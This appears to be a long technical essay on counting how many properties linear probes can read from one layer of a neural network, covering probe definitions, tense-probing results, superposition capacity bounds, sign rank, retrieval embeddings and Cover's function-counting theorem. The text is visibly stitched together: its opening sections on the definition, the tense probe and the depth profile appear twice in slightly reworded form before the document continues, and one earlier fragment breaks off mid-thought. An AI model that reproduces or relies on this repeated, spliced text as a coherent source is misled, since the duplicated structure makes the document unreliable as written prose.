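# Counting the properties that linear probes can read from one layer of a neural network

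## What is counted and how the count is defined

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property of an input, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb, from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. Many probes can read the same layer, so researchers can train one for each property on a long list, count the successes, and repeat the count at every layer. They use these counts as evidence about how much a layer holds and where in the network each kind of information becomes easy to read. The count needs a careful definition because it depends on much besides the network.

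Most of the examples here come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer breaks "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step first adds context from other tokens to each list. The list for "bat", for instance, may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward step then transforms each list separately.

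For each token, a layer produces a list of d numbers called an activation vector, where d is the layer's width. In the open models GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, d is 4,096. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so one running vector passes through the whole network at every token position. This running vector is called the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

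### A tense probe on one layer

Suppose the property is whether the main verb is in the past or present tense. A researcher runs "She drove her car", "She drives her car" and many other labelled sentences through the network and records the activation vector h at one layer, for example at the last token. The probe consists of d weights w and one offset b. It computes the score w·h + b and predicts "past" if the score is positive.

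With a toy width of three, let h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1), w = (1.5, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.3. The score is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.44 − 0.3 = 0.36, so the prediction is "past". Training finds the w and b that best fit the labelled sentences, and the researcher measures accuracy on sentences held out of training. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one set of weights per value and predicts the value with the highest score.

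The standard version of this task comes from *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which describes ten such tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. No main verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe cannot pass by memorising verbs. Even so, a classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained, without using a network, got 77.7% of the test sentences right, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to have the same tense as the main verb. A score of 78% from a layer would therefore be barely better than using the words alone.

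Probes do much better on modern models. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained probes for past, present and future tense on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 348 sentences per tense. The probes reached the maximum F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 1.0 at the best layer, and scored above 0.9 even at the embedding layer, before any attention step.

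Layer-by-layer probing goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Its probes predicted the same classes as the image classifiers they were attached to, so they read a single property at many depths. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), others had already trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties in 2015. The survey also describes problems with how people used the method when it was written.

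### The count and the depth profile

Fix a list P of properties, a layer ℓ and an accuracy threshold τ. For each property p on the list, train a probe on layer ℓ and call its held-out accuracy acc(p, ℓ). The decodability count is

N(ℓ) = the number of properties p in P with acc(p, ℓ) ≥ τ.

The depth profile is N(ℓ) as a function of ℓ.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same condition for a single property. Given a model, a location in it, a distribution of inputs, and a loss and tolerance ε for the property, the property is linearly represented at that location if some weights and offset keep the expected loss at or below ε. If the loss is the share of errors, ε is 1 − τ. This definition requires only that such weights exist, while a count depends on the weights that training found from a finite sample. Passing on enough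 held-out inputs is good evidence that suitable weights exist, but failing is weaker evidence that they don't, because training on more data might have found them.

The count N(ℓ) depends on more than the layer ℓ, though its notation shows only the layer. Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the network and the network's training data. The count depends on all of these, and also on the list of properties tested and the score threshold for counting a property as readable.

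The list matters most, I would guess, for anyone comparing two published counts.

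## What is counted and how the count is defined

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property of an input, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb, from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. Any number of probes can read the same layer, so researchers can train one for each property on a long list, count how many succeed, and repeat the count at every layer. They use these counts as evidence about how much information a layer holds and where each kind becomes easy to read. The count needs a careful definition because it depends on much besides the network.

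Researchers usually study transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer breaks "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in context from earlier tokens, so the list for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. A feed-forward step then transforms each list separately.

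An activation vector is the list of d numbers that a layer produces for one token, where d is the layer's width. The width is 4,096 in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, three open models of moderate size. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so one running vector, called the residual stream, passes through the whole network at every token position. The term is familiar from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

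### A tense probe on one layer

Suppose the property is whether the main verb is past or present. A researcher runs "She drove her car", "She drives her car" and many other labelled sentences through the network and records the activation vector h at one layer, say at the last token. The probe has d weights w and one offset b. It predicts "past" if the score w·h + b is positive.

For example, take a layer of width three, with h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1), w = (1.5, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.3. The score is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.44 − 0.3 = 0.36, so the probe predicts "past". Training picks the w and b that best fit the labelled sentences, and the researcher then measures accuracy on sentences not used in training. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one set of weights per value and predicts the value with the highest score.

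A widely used version of this task comes from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, who built ten such tasks with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences each. They made sure that no main verb form occurred in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe could not pass by memorising verbs. Even so, a classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained got 77.7% of the test sentences right, so a score of 78% from a layer would be barely better than using the words alone. The classifier could infer the main verb's tense from the other verbs, because verbs in the same sentence tend to agree in tense.

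Probes score much higher on modern models. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for past, present and future tense, using 348 training sentences per tense. The probes reached the maximum F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 1.0 at the best layer, and already scored above 0.9 on the embedding layer, before any attention step.

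Probing layer by layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The paper probed image classifiers, and its probes predicted the same classes as the network itself, so they read a single property at many depths. Other researchers had trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties in 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey that also reviews the method's weaknesses.

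### The count and the depth profile

Fix a list P of properties, a layer ℓ and an accuracy threshold τ. For each property p on the list, train a probe on layer ℓ and call its held-out accuracy acc(p, ℓ). The decodability count is

N(ℓ) = the number of properties p in P with acc(p, ℓ) ≥ τ.

The depth profile is N(ℓ) as a function of ℓ.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same condition for a single property. The definition fixes a model, a location in it, a distribution of inputs, and a property with a loss and a tolerance ε. The property is linearly represented at that location if some weights and offset keep the expected loss at or below ε. If the loss is the share of errors, ε is 1 − τ. This definition requires only that such weights exist, while a count depends on the weights that training found from a finite sample. A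 probe that passes on enough held-out inputs is good evidence that suitable weights exist, but a probe that fails is weaker evidence that they don't, because training on more data might have found them.

The count N(ℓ) depends on much more than the layer ℓ shown in the notation. Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the network and the network's training data. The count also depends on the list of properties tested and the score threshold for counting one.

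Researchers must list the properties to test in advance, and a small change in how they word a property can determine whether a probe can read it. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers, with no change to the network. Adding closely related properties to the list can also inflate the count. If a layer represents a number, such as a sum, along one direction, a linear probe can also read whether that number is greater than 10, greater than 20, and so on, and each of these counts as another property.

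The same accuracy threshold means different things for different properties. Always guessing the same answer scores 50% on Conneau and colleagues' tense task and 5% on their twenty-way task about sentence structure, so a score of 80% is much further above this baseline on the second task. Labelling errors also affect what a threshold means. A member of the team checked 200 of the tense sentences by hand and found that the automatic label was right for 85% of them. A probe tested on labels with that error rate can score 90% only by reproducing some of the errors.

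The count also depends on which token the probe reads. Klerings and colleagues got their best scores by adding up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, and somewhat lower scores from the final token alone. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes sweeps in which researchers train a probe for every layer and often every position. Keeping the best position for each property gives a higher count than using one position for all of them.

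The count also depends on the type of probe. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the same vectors from 25 models, and the small network identified words slightly more accurately in most layers. Some of that gain may come from the probe's own learning, which researchers check for with control tasks that use random labels.

A count depends on all of these choices, so two published counts are hard to compare unless the choices match. The shape of a depth profile is somewhat safer to compare than its height, since the list, threshold and data can stay the same from layer to layer, but even the shape is noisy near the peak. For this reason, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), which covers 49 sets of activations from one model, reports the peak layer for each task along with the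 earliest layer within one standard error of the peak and the unbroken range of layers that reach at least 95% of it. Counts could be reported the same way.

### Three meanings of "simultaneously decodable"

If N(ℓ) is 50, then 50 properties each have a probe of their own that passes. Calling these properties "simultaneously decodable" is ambiguous, because the phrase could also mean two things that the count does not measure: that all 50 answers are right on the same activation vector, or that the probes read along 50 separate directions, so that the layer holds 50 different things.

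Joint decoding, which requires every probe to be right on the same input, is much harder than decoding one property. Suppose each of the 50 probes is 95% accurate and their errors are independent. All 50 are then right on only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of inputs, and the average input gets 2.5 wrong answers. For all 50 to be right on 95% of inputs, each probe would need to be about 99.9% accurate.

The 8% figure assumes that the probes' errors are independent. If the errors all fell on the same inputs, the joint figure would be 95%, and if every input were misclassified by at least one probe, it would be zero. Real errors probably cluster on difficult inputs, which would put the figure above 8%, but the fifty separate accuracies are compatible with any value from zero to 95%. Finding the actual figure requires scoring all the probes on the same held-out inputs, which many datasets do not allow. Conneau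 and colleagues, for example, built separate sentence sets for their ten tasks, and some of the sets contain deliberately altered sentences.

The number of readable properties can exceed the number of separate directions. Fifty cut-offs on one number can all be readable, even jointly, along a single direction. Tense and aspect (whether an action is complete, ongoing and so on) are a better example of properties with separate directions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Klerings and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 between the tense and aspect directions, where zero means a right angle. Separate directions do not have to be at right angles. Superposition, which is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, relies on directions that are not all orthogonal.

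In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for 108 concepts from two-digit arithmetic, such as operands, digits and carries, at five layers each of GPT-J, Llama and Pythia, always at the equals sign. Of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept, 1,445 passed, or about 96 concepts per layer. But 78% to 91% of concept pairs, depending on the model and task, had directions closer together than expected by chance. Part of the reason is that arithmetic links some of the concepts. In 23 × 17, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the units digit of the answer and the carry, so a probe for one can succeed by reading the other.

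The 96 concepts that passed cannot all be decoded together, because 51 of the 108 concepts belong to addition problems and 57 to multiplication problems. A concept passed if the average vectors for its different values were further apart than they were under shuffled labels. This test does not measure held-out accuracy, so a concept can pass even when a probe would often give the wrong value for individual problems.

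### Information present and information linearly available

A linear probe can fail to read a property even when the layer contains all the information needed to determine it. In the game Othello, a disc's colour follows from two facts, which are whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has. Suppose a layer stores each fact as +1 or −1 on its own coordinate, so that the product of the two coordinates gives the colour. The four combinations are then the corners of a square, with black on one diagonal and white on the other, and no straight line puts more than three corners on the correct side. A later layer that multiplied the two coordinates would make colour linearly readable without adding any information.

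Each layer of a neural network computes its output from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality it can preserve or lose information about the input but never create it. Alain and Bengio started from this fact and found that linear probes were nevertheless more accurate at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The pixels already contained everything needed to name the object, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

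In a transformer, the inequality applies to all the token vectors of a layer together. A single token's vector can gain information with depth because attention copies it in from other positions. A count at one position can therefore rise either because information arrived from elsewhere or because the information already there was rearranged.

In principle, a transformer loses no information about its prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard language model almost surely sends different prompts to different activation vectors at the last token. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one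 setting of the weights that separates the prompts. Random initial weights therefore make the two vectors equal with probability zero, and because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all pairs at once. They also show that gradient descent cannot concentrate the distribution of weights on one of these zero-volume sets, so the result also holds after training.

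The proof assumes smooth activation functions and treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions. Rounding does not seem to matter much. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts without finding a collision, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found none at any layer of the LLaMA-3 or Qwen models even after rounding activations to 8 bits.

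This makes a count with unlimited probes trivial. Such a probe could read any property that depends only on the text by recovering the text from the vector and looking up the label. Every property on the list would pass, so the count would equal the length of the list at every layer. Recovering the text is feasible. Given the vectors of all the tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

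*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the current token easily in the earliest layers, do worst around the middle of the network, and partly recover later. The injectivity result still applies to these vectors, because in a standard language model each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, which makes every token the last token of a shorter prompt. The vectors therefore contain the token's identity at every layer, and the probe results show how easily a linear probe can read it.

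The count is informative because it is restricted to linear probes. This restriction is a choice, but it is motivated by how networks work. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that the next layer of a network itself amounts to a set of linear probes, one per neuron. A single neuron in that layer could therefore directly pick up any property that a linear probe can read.

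## Theory: how many properties one layer can hold in linearly readable form

A layer of width d produces d numbers, but linear probes can read more than d properties from it except in a special case. In general, the limit depends mostly on how many of the properties are present in the same input, but also strongly on how much error a researcher accepts.

### When every property varies at once

In the special case, a layer stores m numbers z₁, …, z_m that all vary freely. It gives each number a direction and adds up the results: f = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, or f = Az, where the columns of A are the directions. Each number has its own linear probe. If the probes' weights b₁, …, b_m are the columns of a matrix B, their outputs are Bᵀf = BᵀAz. For these outputs to equal z whatever z is, BᵀA must be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But BᵀA has rank at most d, because A has only d rows.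 The probes can therefore read all m numbers exactly only if m ≤ d.

This limits the number of linearly independent values, not the number of probes that succeed. For example, adding the weights of a probe for the number of nouns to those of a probe for the number of verbs gives a third probe that reads the total.

Allowing small errors doesn't raise the limit much either. In the theoretical literature, a feature is a property with a numerical value, usually zero when the property is absent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a layer with d dimensions stores m uncorrelated features with equal variance, even the best linear probes leave m − d features' worth of variance unexplained. With 8,192 such features in 4,096 dimensions, that is half of the total variance.

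### Sparsity and superposition

Most properties of text are absent from most texts. For example, few sentences mention whales, and few are in Welsh. The sparsity k is the largest number of features that are active (nonzero) in any one input. When k is small, features can share dimensions, because only active features interfere with a probe.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, in which two features, z₁ and z₂, share a single dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores h = z₁ − z₂. If h is 1, only the first feature is present, and if h is −1, only the second is. If h is 0, either both are present or both are absent. A linear classifier that predicts the first feature is present whenever h > 0.5 is therefore wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p², or for one input in 10,000 when p = 0.01.

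A linear regression on the same number explains only half of the variance of either feature, however small p is, because the second feature lowers the predicted value of the first whenever it appears. Setting negative outputs to zero, as the ReLU activation function does, removes this error and raises the explained share to 99% at p = 0.01. So the decodability count for this layer is two if the test is 99.9% classification accuracy, and zero if the test is a linear regression that explains 90% of the variance.

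This arrangement is a small example of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Any number of arrows fits in a plane, so the idea is useful only if we also require that some decoder can recover the features. Recovery can fail with three features in a plane at 120° to each other. If only one feature is active, a ReLU decoder recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the vector is the same as for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

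### Storing along directions versus reading with linear probes

Superposition raises the question of how many features a layer can hold before linear probes stop working. Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng answer a worst-case version of this question in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that f = Az, meaning each feature adds a fixed direction to the activation vector. Linear accessibility is the claim that a linear probe can recover each feature's value to within an error ε for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1.

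The output of the probe for feature i is

b_i·f = z_i (b_i·a_i) + the sum of z_j (b_i·a_j) over all other features j.

The sum is the interference. It depends on how much a feature's probe overlaps with the other features' directions, not on how much the directions overlap with each other. The paper constructs an example in which linear probes can recover every feature even though all the feature directions lie within a narrow cone, with cosines above 0.9, and each probe is almost at right angles to the feature it reads. The example needs vectors much longer than 1, and the paper proves that this cannot happen when all lengths are close to 1. Still, the overlapping concept directions that Kumar and colleagues found in arithmetic tasks do not by themselves show that probes would confuse those concepts.

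Up to constant factors, the widths needed for m features are:

- **Any decoder:** d of order k log(m/k) is enough.
- **Linear probes, sufficient:** d of order k² log m is enough.
- **Linear probes, necessary:** d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

The bound for any decoder comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. Its decoder picks the z with the smallest total absolute value among all those that would produce the observed f. A linear probe can't do this because the operation isn't linear.

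In all three bounds, m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features that linear probes can read can grow exponentially with the layer's width, provided that few are active together. The required width grows much faster with k, the number of active features. Doubling k roughly doubles the width required for a nonlinear decoder and roughly quadruples the width required for linear probes.

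### Why linear reading costs k²

The sufficient width follows from choosing feature directions at random. If each entry of A is ±1/√d, with the sign decided by a coin toss, every column has length 1, and the overlap between two columns is an average of d random signs. The chance that this average exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of columns, so once d passes (4/μ²) log m, some choice of signs keeps every overlap below μ. If each feature's own direction is used as its probe, at most k active features interfere, each by less than μ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the total interference below ε. The width is then about 4k² log m / ε². It grows with k² because the overlaps have to shrink in proportion to 1/k, and random overlaps shrink only in proportion to 1/√d.

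The necessary width is harder to prove because the proof must rule out every choice of A and B, including the narrow cone. It is not enough to show that many directions in few dimensions must overlap. The proof works by finding 2k features that each shift the output of one other feature's probe by more than ε/k. At least k of these shifts have the same sign, so an input with only k such features active moves the probe's output more than ε from its correct value of zero.

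To find such a probe, the paper uses a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003. It states that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and every other entry smaller than η must have rank at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)). The matrix BᵀA has diagonal entries close to 1 but rank at most d. If d is below the claimed bound, Alon's theorem with η = ε/k implies that the off-diagonal entries in the submatrix for any r = m/(4k + 1) features cannot all be small. Every group of r features therefore contains at least one pair that interferes.

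The last step turns this into a statement about a single probe. Consider a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between any two features that interfere. Turán's theorem in graph theory gives the minimum number of lines needed for every group of r dots to contain at least one connected pair, and here that minimum is at least m²/2r − m/2. When these lines are divided among the m probes, some probe must have at least m/2r − 1/2 interfering features, which equals 2k.

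Most probes in a decodability count classify a feature as present or absent rather than report its value. The paper shows that both tasks need the same width, up to constants, if the probes must be right on every sparse input. If each probe is scaled so that its own feature contributes 1 to the score, the cut-off must be below 1, because the score has to pass it when that feature is the only one active. By the argument above, there are k other features whose combined interference is as large as the feature's own signal, so the probe can be wrong when they are active. Adding an offset or a ReLU does not help, because neither changes the order of the scores.

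### A million features, a hundred of them active

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts (m) with 100 active at once (k). With natural logarithms and all constants set to one, k log(m/k) is about 920 and (k²/log k) log(m/k) is about 20,000. A common transformer width, 4,096, is well above the first figure and far below the second. Solved for k instead, the same formulas allow a layer of that width about 545 active concepts with a nonlinear decoder and about 38 with linear probes.

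These figures illustrate the size of the gap better than they estimate the capacity of any real layer, because the actual constants in the bounds are not one. With ε = 0.5, the random construction needs 4k² log m / ε² ≈ 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own dimension. The lower bound for reading values does not apply to this example, because it requires ε to exceed √5·k^1.5/√m. Here that is 2.2, more than twice the largest value a feature can take. The classification theorem requires only that k be below √m, which holds, but its proof reuses a step that seems to need m above roughly 4k³, or 4 million.

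More importantly for probe counts, all these bounds concern the worst input, whereas researchers measure average accuracy, which can be very different. Suppose the million directions are random unit vectors, each probe uses its feature's own direction, and active features have the value 1. Each active feature then adds a random amount, with standard deviation 1/√d, to the score of an absent one. These amounts partly cancel, so the sum over k active features has standard deviation √(k/d) rather than k/√d. At k = 100 and d = 4,096, that is 0.16. A cut-off of 0.5 is then 3.2 standard deviations away, and the interference exceeds it about 0.07% of the time.

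Each probe would therefore score 99.93% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative inputs, and a decodability count with any ordinary threshold would include all million features. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, the million probes together produce about 690 false alarms on every input, alongside 100 true detections, so only about one detection in eight is real.

Plain accuracy on natural text would not reveal the problem, and could even make a useless probe look good. Each feature is active in one input in 10,000 on average, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would be right 99.99% of the time.

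The number of false alarms, 690 per input, depends heavily on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces them to about 4 per input, but the probes then miss about 3 of the 100 active features. Training on balanced data will usually put the cut-off near 0.5, because interference is about equally large whether or not the feature is present. So a sizeable part of the false-alarm problem comes from the training set rather than the layer.

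Reading every feature correctly on a typical input takes more width, but far less than the worst case requires. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) proves that a width of order k log m is enough if the guarantee only has to hold with high probability for any one input, instead of for all inputs at once. With the constants from that proof and no noise, about 15,300 dimensions keep all million scores within 0.5 of their true values on 99% of draws. Achieving the same tolerance on every input took 2.2 million dimensions in the random construction. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well where failures were rare.

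*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives sharper thresholds for a similar random model. When its formula is applied to single features, all million answers become right at a width of about 11,000 with a cut-off of 0.5, or about 6,900 with the best cut-off. The paper also shows that once the length of the activation vector is known, the scores of the absent features are independent. So in this model errors do not cluster on difficult inputs, and at a width of 4,096 with a cut-off of 0.5, the chance that an input produces no false alarm is effectively zero.

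Their main results concern combinations of features. A probe for "both i and j are present" can add the probes for i and j and use a higher cut-off. A million features have about 500 billion such pairs, and by the same formula the width needed to read all of them correctly is about 20,600 with the best cut-off, only three times the width for the million single features. The number of readable properties is therefore a poor measure of a layer's capacity. Errors on pairs cluster, since a large error in the score for feature i can cause errors on many pairs that contain i. As a result, the *expected* number of errors can be large even at widths where most inputs have none.

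All of this assumes that features have random directions and occur in random combinations, which isn't true for real text. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may point in similar directions. The overlap makes a probe more accurate on ordinary text but less accurate on a story about Christmas in July. An input chosen to mislead a probe can cause much larger errors. In the random model, activating the 100 features that align best with one probe would add about 6 to its score, compared with a signal of 1. Such an input may never occur in practice, but high average accuracy doesn't rule it out.

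### Features that the next layer can use

The next layer cannot always use a property in further computation even if a linear probe can classify it, although that layer's neurons act as linear probes. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two conditions for a feature that is either 0 or 1. A feature is *weakly* linearly represented, or linearly separable, if some direction gives every input with the feature a higher score than every input without it. It is *ε-linearly represented* if some direction gives every input a score within ε of the feature's value. For 0/1 features, this second condition is the same as linear accessibility.

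The difference matters when the network combines two features. If both are ε-linearly represented, one neuron can compute whether both are present by adding their scores, subtracting 1, and applying a ReLU. The result is at most 2ε when either feature is missing and at least 1 − 2ε when both are present.

Now suppose the features are only separable, with scores from 0.01 to 10 when a feature is present and from −10 to 0 when it is absent. An input with both features might give scores of 0.01 and 0.01, while an input with only one gives 10 and −1. The scores sum to 0.02 for the first input and 9 for the second, so a threshold on the sum can't reliably detect when both features are present. The layer could first clip each score to 0 or 1, but this would take weights of around 100, which would also amplify any noise. Separability also sets no minimum gap between the scores for present and absent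 features, so the weights might need to be even larger. Hänni and colleagues prove that for some separable features, no choice of weights in the next layer makes "both present" or "either present" linearly separable, even when the two features' probe directions are orthogonal.

Counting decodable properties by probe accuracy treats both kinds of feature alike. Comparing the spread of scores within each class with the gap between the classes would come closer to measuring what the next layer can use.

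Even ε-linear representation does not show that a network has learned a property. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights, given m sparse input features, almost always ε-linearly represents the conjunction of every pair of them. The width it needs grows only with a power of log m. Probes could thus cleanly read a very large number of conjunctions from an untrained layer.

### Sign rank

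The k² bounds assume that each feature adds a fixed direction to the activation vector. A network might arrange its vectors in some cleverer way, and sign rank measures what is possible then. Write a table with a row for each input and a column for each property, with +1 where the input has the property and −1 where it doesn't. The sign rank of the table is the smallest rank of any real matrix whose entries have the same signs. A matrix of rank d splits into one vector of length d per row and one per column. Sign rank is therefore the smallest width at which *some* placement of activation vectors and of hyperplanes through the origin gets every entry right. (Cover's counting theorem, by contrast, counts the ways in which hyperplanes can split a given set of points.)

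The number of dimensions needed can be surprisingly small. Suppose each input has exactly one property from a numbered list. For an input with property 5, let the activation vector be (−24.5, 10, −1), and let the probe for property t have weights (1, t, t²). The score is −24.5 + 10t − t², which equals 0.5 − (t − 5)². It is positive for t = 5 and negative for every other whole number. The same construction works for any other property, so three dimensions are enough for a list of any length. For inputs with up to k properties, a polynomial of degree 2k works in the same way and needs 2k + 1 dimensions, a bound that goes back to a 1985 paper by Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl. If each input has up to 100 properties, 201 dimensions are enough for a million linear probes to be right on every input.

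The trick would not work in a real network, because it needs too much numerical precision. For an input with the millionth property, the probes have to distinguish +0.5 from −0.5 in a sum whose terms are around 10¹². A useful measure of this problem is the margin, which is the smallest distance between any score and zero when all vectors have length 1. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) calculates the margin that the 2k + 1 construction guarantees. For a million properties with 100 present at once, it is below 10⁻¹²⁶⁰, which is far too small for the number formats that neural networks use.

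They also find the width needed for a good margin. If every combination of k properties occurs, the best margin possible in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k), or 0.05 for k = 100. A width of order k log(m/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. That is the same rate as for nonlinear recovery, even though every probe here is linear. The earlier bounds therefore have an extra factor of k because they require both that features are stored as a plain sum and that linear probes read them on every input. Dropping either requirement removes the extra factor. One question Garg, Kleinberg and Peng left open was how their bounds change when the representation is nonlinear, and this result answers much of it.

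Bangachev and colleagues were responding to work on search engines. Many search engines turn each query and each document into one vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the query's. This is the same problem as probing, with queries as inputs and documents as properties. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, originally used sign rank to bound the dimension needed to represent a given table of which documents are relevant to which queries. The bound is correct but weak, because when each query has k relevant documents, the sign rank depends only on k, not on the size of the collection. In a revised version, they replaced it with a bound that includes a margin γ. Under this bound, the dimension must be at least the logarithm of the number of k-document subsets,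 divided by log(1 + 1/γ). For a million documents, k = 100 and γ = 0.05, the dimension must be at least 335.

Their experiments show that a trained model can fall far short of what its width permits. They wrote 46 short documents listing things that people like, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. When they optimised the vectors directly for this table, 12 dimensions were enough. Yet the best embedding models they tested, with up to 4,096 dimensions, placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the top two.

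Even with direct optimisation, the number of dimensions needed depends on the training objective. With two relevant documents per query, the theoretical minimum is 5 dimensions. Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 for a collection of 100 documents. Bangachev and colleagues used a different loss function and got close to 5, almost regardless of the number of documents.

Tables that are not sparse can require far more dimensions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs one for which the required dimension grows exponentially with the parameter that sets the table's size. The proof subtracts each query's cut-off from its row in the matrix of dot products. This raises the rank by at most one and gives a matrix whose signs match the table, so an embedding in d dimensions can exist only if the table's sign rank is at most d + 1.

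## Statistics: how dimension, sample size and many tests inflate a count

The theoretical limits describe the best possible probes, but researchers train theirs on a limited set of labelled examples. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 1,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a count based on training accuracy can include properties that the layer does not represent. A small training set can also hide properties that the layer represents well.

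### Cover's function-counting theorem

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact number of labellings that a linear probe can fit. Take n activation vectors in d dimensions. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide them into two groups, and each division is a dichotomy. Assume that the vectors are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of dichotomies that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is then

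C(n, d) = 2 · [binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, d−1)],

where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) briefly sets out the proof, which adds one vector at a time. Each separable dichotomy of the first n vectors gives at least one separable dichotomy of n + 1 vectors, because a separating hyperplane puts the new vector on one side or the other. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new vector, it gives two, because a slight tilt can put that vector on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given vector uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(n, d−1) dichotomies. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1). A single vector can go on either side, so C(1, d) = 2, and repeating the step gives the formula. In a plane, for example, a line through the origin can separate 6 of the 8 dichotomies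 of three vectors and 8 of the 16 dichotomies of four.

Cover and Efron credit Steiner with the two- and three-dimensional cases of this result in 1826, and Schläfli with the general case.

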